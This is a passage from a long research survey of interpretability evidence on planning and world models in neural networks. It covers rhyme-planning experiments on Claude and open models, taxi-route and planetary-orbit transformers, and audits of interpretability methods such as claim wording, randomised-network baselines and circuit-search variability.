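They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected feature overrode the rhyme. One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents an idea as well as a particular word.

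Like the edits to the stored plan in Sokoban, these results are much stronger evidence of planning than decoding a future word. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other half, or Haiku does not always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter, and they chose their examples, which they call "existence proofs", from these successes. The test of different positions and the analysis of "like" used only the carrot couplet.

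### Three claims in one result

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits the result for Haiku into three claims:

1. The edit works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break, before the model has written the line.
3. A plan is stored there, in the form of active features for the planned word.

The first claim is weak evidence of planning without the other two. Even in a model that improvises, an edit would work at only one position, just before the rhyme, because there it would act directly on the next word. A model has to carry the choice of rhyme across a whole line only if the effective position is the line break.

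All three claims could be true without the stored word shaping the line. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The stored word must cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and it must cause the model to write words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. Haiku's switch from a comparison to "a powerful habit" is evidence of backward planning.

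### An accountant and the word "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's study of open Qwen-3 models is not fully independent of the Haiku paper. Emmanuel Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the Haiku paper, and Michael Hanna did the Qwen-3 work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

They first tested planning only one word ahead. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the upcoming noun. In a second task, the model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to continue with "is" because the next number is 1.

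All five models analysed, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In the task with the dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could do the arithmetic but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the "accountant" features and their equivalents for other nouns. Setting these features to zero where a model had answered correctly lowered the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying them by five where a model had failed raised it sharply. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models choose by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

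A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped, so most of their influence must pass through other features. Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, which would not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1", the start of a phrase like "is 1 dog left", is a much less likely unit.

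The boosting also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. When they fail, far fewer planning features are active. Interventions on this task gave evidence of both forward and backward planning, over a distance of one word.

### Couplets that seldom build towards their rhyme

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

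Its attribution graphs look different from Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the sound "-ayed", which led to "laid".

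To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% when words that share only a vowel sound also counted. This is a fair success rate, since these models often fail to rhyme even without interference.

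The edit also changed the middle of the line. To test whether the new words prepare for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, and had the model supply it while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. If the new words did prepare for it, the model should have reached the new rhyme more often from the edited line, but it did so about equally often from both. Without steering, the model still completed the edited line with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning, although the results for the larger models lean slightly towards it.

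They did find a few features that prepare short phrases, such as one that promotes "night" and is active before the model writes "in the night". When they injected such features into simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote the whole phrase rather than just the word, and larger models did so more often. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

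Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler intervention that needs no transcoder. They studied 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They prepared 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or "light".

For each model, they averaged the activations at one token over the lines in each family. The difference between two averages gives a direction for steering, for example:

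s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

Adding the steering vector s at a single token in a line ending in "wing" should make the model rhyme with "light" instead. This worked in every model when s was added at the last word of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering.

This result alone is weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, and steering there worked mostly in early layers, where it may amount to replacing the word in the prompt. A model that didn't plan ahead would also switch to the new rhyme.

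The wording of the second line is better evidence of planning. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure such changes, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word, so that only the rest of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models chose a word from the new family at a similar rate.

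Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions. Pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in its answers, and similar changes occurred in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen's negative result for couplets does not necessarily contradict this, because their test set a different standard. They kept the first line, which continued to suggest the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, so a line could pass if just one or two words pointed to the right ending, as "golden" may do in "bathed in a golden light".

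Both studies also found that the rhyme takes effect late. Maar and colleagues traced the steering in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which accounted for 59–93% of the effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they influenced word choice mostly near the second line's end. The two sets of results are compatible if open models prepare the last few words for the rhyme rather than the whole line. That would count as backward planning, but over a shorter distance than in Haiku, where the stored word affected "like", three words before the end.

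### Which token holds the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line does not test the claim about the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined the line break in three families of open models, first by decoding and then by intervention.

Linear probes predicted the rhyming word a model was about to write better from its activations at the line break than from those at the first token of the second line. This advantage grew with model size in all three model families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was not clearly different from zero. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

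Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token, in all layers, from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the word from the prompt that supplied the activations.

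| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

The other ten models tested never exceeded 7% at the line break. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but copying the activations there had almost no effect.

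In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui also copied activations one layer at a time. Up to about layer 30, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. After that, it depended on the line break, where the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme.

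Maar and colleagues had found the same exception. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the model types they studied, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. It also changed the wording of the second line much as steering at the last word did. Two teams using different interventions therefore agree that in at least one open model, as in Haiku, the rhyme depends on information held at the line break.

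In the models with rates near zero, the original word was still in the prompt, where the model could read it directly. The patching test therefore shows that the line break cannot override that word, but the line break may still have some influence. For Gemma-3 27B, the test shows that the line break controls the rhyme, but not that it stores a chosen word such as "rabbit". The five heads read from the last word of the first line and may pass on only its sound, in which case the model would choose a rhyming word later. Ma and Rui add that the information may matter only when an experimenter inserts it.

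### The carrot couplet in a small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to a version of Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They used decoding to select candidate features that promote a word the model writes later. They counted candidates as plans only if suppressing them changed the next token and at least one of the tokens leading up to the later word, and made the later word disappear.

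No features passed the test in the couplet. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues take this as a sign of improvisation.

The same model met their criteria in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which the program selects with the index 1. Suppressing a feature that promotes "1" made the model close a bracket too early and leave out the instruction to sort by that element. In another task, the earliest planning feature, which promotes the "2" in a formula, is in the first layer, on the word "find" in the task description. A feature so early in the network may have little to do with a particular digit in a later formula, and suppressing it could have disturbed how the model read the task.

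### A stress test on open models

Jacopin repeated the experiment on positions with four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using openly available cross-layer transcoders. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He submitted an earlier version of the study to a workshop track on reproducibility, and reviewers' objections shaped several of the study's experiments.

In the first experiment, each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, at one token position at a time. In each of the seven combinations, the intervention worked at only one position, which agrees with the first of the three claims. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Intervening at the line breaks had no effect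 on the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of the injected word "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. Only one other combination reached a probability high enough to change the model's output.

Random directions never raised a word's probability above 0.3%, but they also had their largest effect at the last token, so the effect peaks there because that is where an edit most directly influences the next word. An earlier paper by Jacopin described the same pattern as a replication of the Haiku result. The stress test corrects this, since the pattern reproduces only the first claim.

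A model with only one word left to write has little to plan, so Jacopin ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole fourth line. The table gives the results for one of the Gemma combinations, out of 720 lines in each column.

| Lines that | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| begin with the injected word | 0 | 703 |
| end in the injected rhyme | 21 | 38 |
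| end in the injected rhyme and do not contain the injected word | 17 | 0 |

The edit strongly affected the next word but not the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still rhymes with the original poem. The rise from 21 to 38 comes from lines that contain the injected word, many of which repeat it at the end. Jacopin chose the stricter count after seeing the data and presents it as exploratory, but the other three combinations in this experiment showed no clear change in rhyme with any counting method.

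All these edits depend on finding the right features. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to what caused its last word. This method can find a feature that represents "rabbit" at the line break, as well as a separate feature that makes the model say "rabbit" at the end. Jacopin did not have the attribution tools to do this for his transcoders on his hardware, so he searched for features whose output directly promotes a rhyming word. This search favours features that act just before the word appears, so his edits could have missed a plan stored in some other form.

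To remove this weakness, he copied the entire activations at the line break, without any transcoder. He used pairs of poems that were identical except for the word at the end of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. When he copied the line break's activations from one poem into the other at every layer, 11 of 1,260 composed lines took the source poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying. Chance could explain this difference, and the experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the two line breaks differed slightly, so there was some information to copy.

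This last test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model rarely rhymed on poems of this form. Its result agrees with that of Nainani and colleagues, who found no planning in a model of the same size and family.

### Why this limits the claim without refuting it

Jacopin calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" and estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than his models. A large model can have a mechanism that a small one lacks. In Gemma-3, for example, copying at the line break had almost no effect at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters but changed two-thirds of the rhymes at 27 billion. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning grows with model size, at least in their simpler tasks.

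But size can't be the whole explanation. Gemma2 with 9 billion parameters responds to steering at the line break, while Llama-3 with 70 billion does not take its rhyme from there in the patching test. Nobody has explained what sets these Gemma models apart. Most of the open models tested so far do not store a rhyme at the line break, so the Haiku study's finding can't be assumed to apply to large language models in general.

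The original paper reported a mechanism in one model and said that similar ones might or might not exist elsewhere. Forward planning is common in open models if it means that an early edit changes a later rhyme, but in most cases the edit acts on the word that sets the rhyme. So far, planning a particular word at the line break and building the whole line towards it has been shown only in Claude models.

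### What only Anthropic has checked

Haiku's weights and the transcoder used to study it are private. No outside group has confirmed that features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, that the edit works only there, that these features cause the word "like", or that injected words end the line in 70% of cases. Maar and colleagues say the findings cannot be independently reproduced.

According to Jacopin, the published description also leaves out the steering strengths and baseline probabilities that a replication would need. In his own experiments, the best strength varied by a factor of 25 between combinations, and replacing one injected feature with another increased an effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times.

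Several outside groups have checked the general method by rebuilding attribution graphs on small open models, and have reproduced many of the original findings, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The mechanisms in these small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

The only follow-up on a Claude model comes from Anthropic itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot couplet to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activations. The descriptions of the activations at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit"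 to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and used the difference between the two to steer Opus at the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can also contain invented details, which is why the researchers needed the steering test. The result adds useful support from a second method and a second model, but it uses the same poem, and some of the same people worked on both studies. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have been trained on its "rabbit" ending. Repeating the experiment on unpublished poems would remove that doubt.

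## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: sceptical first results under follow-up

Early studies of Othello, chess, Sokoban and rhymes all reported that networks had a world model or a plan. Two much-cited studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University instead reported that networks can predict taxi routes and planetary orbits almost perfectly without a sound model of the streets or the physics. These sceptical results have held up no better than the positive ones. Later studies reproduced the failures but linked many of them to particular training choices, and one found a largely accurate street map inside a network that had seemed to lack one.

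### Good directions and an impossible map

The 2024 study that introduced the compression and distinction tests was mainly about Manhattan, which Vafa and colleagues represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and trained transformers to predict the next move without giving them the map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between places, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

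All three networks predicted legal moves nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network's routes were the shortest possible for 97% of the pairs of places left out of training. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by replacing some moves at random, as in their Othello experiment. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid and the compression score, which measures whether two routes to the same place lead to the same predictions.

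| Training routes | Compression | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, using a method that added a false street only when a route left no alternative. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. A few random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers mislabelled moves in correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

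### The street map inside one network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over visits to it and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

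To test whether the network uses this information, they "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its real position and adding the one for another intersection. If the destination is one move north of the real position and one move east of the other intersection, a network that chooses "east" after this edit is using the stored position. The edit worked in 93% of the 200 cases that they also used to tune it, compared with 8% for the directions of random intersections. Across all 24,877 suitable cases, it worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested.

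The network also stores how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, supplied a move and checked which other intersection's direction strengthened most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of the street segments tested. A separate pair of directions encodes which way the destination lies. Deleting this pair cut the share of distant destinations reached from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves remained legal.

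The network can make illegal moves when it misidentifies its current intersection. The directions that represent its thousands of intersections overlap heavily, and if the signal for the true position weakens, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Most of these errors don't cause illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. The illegal moves are concentrated late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such positions were very rare in training, where the typical ride started 9 moves from its destination, whereas the rides used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of the test positions but produced 57.4% of the illegal moves.

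Errors in tracking position may also explain why the network's map looked worse than one made from random mislabelling. A network that tracks its position incorrectly can continue along streets that exist elsewhere, and the reconstruction then puts those streets in the wrong place.

When Beckmann and colleagues restored the correct position after every move, the share of fully legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on rides with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Weak position signals therefore explain only some of the failures on detours, since more than a quarter of those rides still failed with the correct position restored.

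The study also found that a network can get a low compression score even when its activations identify the correct intersection. They did so at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs inspected, but 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination further away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is. The championship Othello network's score of zero may need the same check.

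### Where the taxi result still stands

Beckmann and colleagues found no comparable map in the two networks trained on efficient routes. The directions in these networks reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. A trained probe identified the intersection in the shortest-route network 92.3% of the time, but edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi in only 20.5% of cases, so there is only weak evidence that the network uses this position information.

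The amount of training does not fully explain this difference. The network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), though from fewer distinct routes. As with random games in Othello, the random walks may help because they are more varied and include turns an efficient driver would never take.

The network's design may matter too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained narrower networks with 48 layers and 88 million parameters on the random walks, because tracking a position takes many successive steps. They also changed the test so that it did not require longer planning than training had. On the original detour test, Beckmann and colleagues found that one of these networks succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with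 63.1% for the original network, which is about 17 times larger. However, the smaller network was trained on six passes through its data, and the larger one on only one.

### Testing a network by how it generalises

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that how a network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task shows what it has learned. They called their test an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test changes the network.

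One of their examples closely resembles the counter on five squares. The test would run like this:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1. Say that squares 1 and 4 get a 1 and the others a 0.
2. Fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on 100 lists of moves labelled by the square where the counter ends up.
3. Record the labels it predicts for new lists, then start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

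A network that generalises by the counter's position should always give the same label to two lists that end on the same square. It should often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. The test has one score for each requirement:

respecting the state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. On a five-square strip, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

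### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, made each bin a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

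In Newton's physics, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on small tasks in which the answer was a weighted sum of these quantities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between star and planet, which Newton's law gives as

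F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true state, and predicted each force from the most similar known cases, led to the correct law every time.

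A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the positions may not have revealed the masses. But the formula was also wrong for a second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had learned different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### The same test on Othello

The Othello result seems to conflict with the evidence that Othello networks store and use the board. A transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves.

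The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a network can store the board and still score low on distinguishing boards. The test used 210 openings that contained the same moves in different orders, so many of the boards probably differed by only a few discs. It then gave each board a random label. A network that stores the board square by square would have similar activations for similar boards, so it would tend to give them the same label.

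Training on Othello helped with less arbitrary tasks in the same study. When fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. Grouping positions by their legal moves also does not rule out a more precise representation. The taxi network trained on random walks groups intersections by legal moves but still distinguishes between those in the same group.

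### Fitting an ellipse and computing a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first attributed the orbit network's failure to its tokens. The network starts with no information about which of the 7,000 bins are neighbours and has to learn this from data. In the released network, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its learned representation with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such a representation.

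In small experiments with sine waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. Liu and colleagues then made three changes, testing them on simpler data with one planet per star:

1. They used the coordinates themselves as inputs instead of tokens. Nearby positions now had similar inputs, but small errors accumulated over many steps, and predicted planets fell into the star or flew away.
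2. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with such errors. With the best settings for each, it predicted orbits better than the versions with tokens.
3. They reduced the number of past positions available to the network from 100 to two.

After the first two changes, the network still did not represent force precisely. Linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. After the third change, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

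The two networks seem to predict in different ways. A network that fits an ellipse uses a long stretch of the orbit to estimate the curve's length, width and orientation, then continues along it without needing to calculate a force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, before Newton explained them by gravity.

A network that computes a force needs only the last two positions:

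next position = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

A planet circles a star at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it towards the star by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

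The force method did not give better predictions. Networks given more past positions were more accurate over many steps, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This helps explain why ordinary training on long sequences does not lead to Newton's law.

The repair also relies on the simpler data. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, while the stars in the original data ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions could not have computed the forces in the original data.

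### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspected that the sceptical result came from how the network was tested rather than how it was trained. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and the same training method. Before any fine-tuning, a linear probe on its activations predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on solar systems unlike those in training, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After fine-tuning on forces, as in the original study, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05.

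Fine-tuning changed the network's later layers and weakened their information about speed and distance, but information about mass survived. Internò and colleagues blame this on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

Their result shows that the failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence about what the network contained beforehand, but not that the network had learned Newton's law. The force is a simple but nonlinear function of position, so a linear probe on raw positions is a weak baseline. The formula they extracted from their probe had a 1/r² term, but also an extra term involving distance and mass. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, well below the 0.999 in the network that Liu and colleagues restricted to two positions.

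The two diagnoses are compatible. Later layers can still work out positions from poor token representations, and the original network must have done this to predict orbits so accurately. It could then have stored an approximation of the force that careless fine-tuning later removed.

### Narrowed more than overturned

The follow-up showed that the taxi claim was wrong about the random-walk network, which has a usable map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The claim still holds for the two networks trained on efficient routes, including the one with the most impressive routes.

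The orbit claim has also narrowed. Internò and colleagues reproduced the failure after fine-tuning, so the original result still describes how such a network adapts to a new task, which matters to anyone hoping to reuse a scientific model for another purpose. As a claim about what transformers can learn from orbits, it holds only for some choices of input, context length and data. It is still unknown whether any of these networks uses a stored force, because neither follow-up changed the force to see whether the predicted orbit would change to match.

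Affirmative studies often assumed that a network uses the information that can be decoded from it. The sceptical studies also inferred too much when they took failure on a demanding test to mean that the network had no world model. Unusually long rides or the fine-tuning itself could also have caused the failure.

In a newer sceptical study, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) try to separate these causes. They tested three systems, each with a learned simulator of its surroundings, on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some systems that learned from images earned high rewards even though their simulators' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. For one system, the researchers removed the parts trained to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the simulator alone. Performance collapsed on two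 of the three tasks in versions that had learned from images, but held up in versions with accurate simulators, most of which had learned from exact positions and velocities. The sceptical conclusion therefore applies only to certain inputs and tasks.

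## How the field has audited its own methods

Some studies that reported world models, and some that questioned them, concluded more than their tests could show. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how common such problems are across interpretability research. They have compared the wording of papers with their evidence, applied standard methods to untrained networks, repeated one analysis under thousands of settings and rerun published code.

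### Wording that goes further than the method

Joshi and colleagues, who argue that interpretability papers should state their claims in causal terms, ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They rated each claim twice on a three-step ladder, by what its method can show and by what its wording asserts. The lowest step is association, which is all a probe can establish. The middle step is the effect of an intervention such as activation patching. The top step covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or about the one mechanism responsible for a behaviour.

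A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher step than its method. For example, if researchers patch some components and then call them "the circuit", the gap is one step, because other components might produce the same behaviour. If they train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a property, the gap is two steps.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and rated the claims. The researchers defined the steps, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. The wording of 53.5% of claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, 41.1% by one step and 12.4% by two. The total falls to 47.0% without the 12 claims whose gap depends only on a conventional verb or the word "the".

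Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then re-rated every claim with fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus 4.5 at 41.9% this time. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.66 on the methods but 0.56 on the wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. The raters therefore had the most trouble deciding what common verbs assert. The study's own materials are inconsistent about "encodes", which the raters' instructions put on the top step and a checklist for authors puts on the lowest.

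Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The raters treated "may encode" as "encodes" and ignored qualifications elsewhere in a paper. One worked example was strongly worded, but several groups had independently replicated its findings. The researchers also recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, but the part of their analysis script that would compare replication with wording is switched off, so the study can't show whether strongly worded claims replicate less often.

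The two-step gap occurs in claims about planning, since Dong and colleagues argued from probes alone that language models plan their responses. But checking the wording of claims would miss other errors, such as the Othello paper's mistake about nonlinearity, which came from its choice of labels.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many places that some will match almost any pattern by chance, and an analysis can report those matches as real unless it corrects for the number of comparisons.

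Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found a similar result in a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared its activation patterns with each review's sentiment, positive or negative. Many patterns passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, which one in twenty unrelated patterns would pass by chance. A simple probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent.

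Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out a standard correction that removes the effect, which is why they describe this as the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a randomised network. Probes can produce such effects because even a randomised network passes on information about the words it receives, as Zhang and Bowman found for parts of speech.

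Earlier studies had found that several other methods, including sparse autoencoders and automated circuit search, could produce plausible explanations of random networks. Some of these methods use interventions, so intervening does not by itself prevent the problem. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper cause is that incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. This happens with probes because many different models fit the same data, and with interventions because a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour. Leela has a mild form of the second problem, since one attention head partly duplicates the head that carries information about the third move.

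Méloux and colleagues propose running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and testing whether the trained network gives a clearly different result. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or use a version from partway through training, to find out where an effect comes from. For probes, the comparison with a random network removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller, but Méloux and colleagues still call it "a low bar".

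The main probes on Othello-GPT and Leela meet this standard, because they did far better on the trained networks than on untrained ones. The Othello edits are even harder to explain this way, because an untrained network can't predict legal moves, so an edit would have no such ability to redirect.

Comparison with a randomised network is less useful for maps in language models. Such a network has learned no word statistics, so a map could easily pass the test and still contain nothing beyond those statistics. The word vectors that Barenholtz used are a better comparison.

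### One behaviour under thousands of settings

An analysis can also depend on choices that a paper barely mentions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much such choices matter in the search for a circuit, a set of connections inside a network that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. The study examines whether two competent analysts would describe the same system in the same way, as they should if companies are to use circuits in the technical documentation that EU law requires.

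The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection, how to score a circuit, which prompts to use and how large the circuit could be. Every option came from published software. One crashed whenever it ran, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

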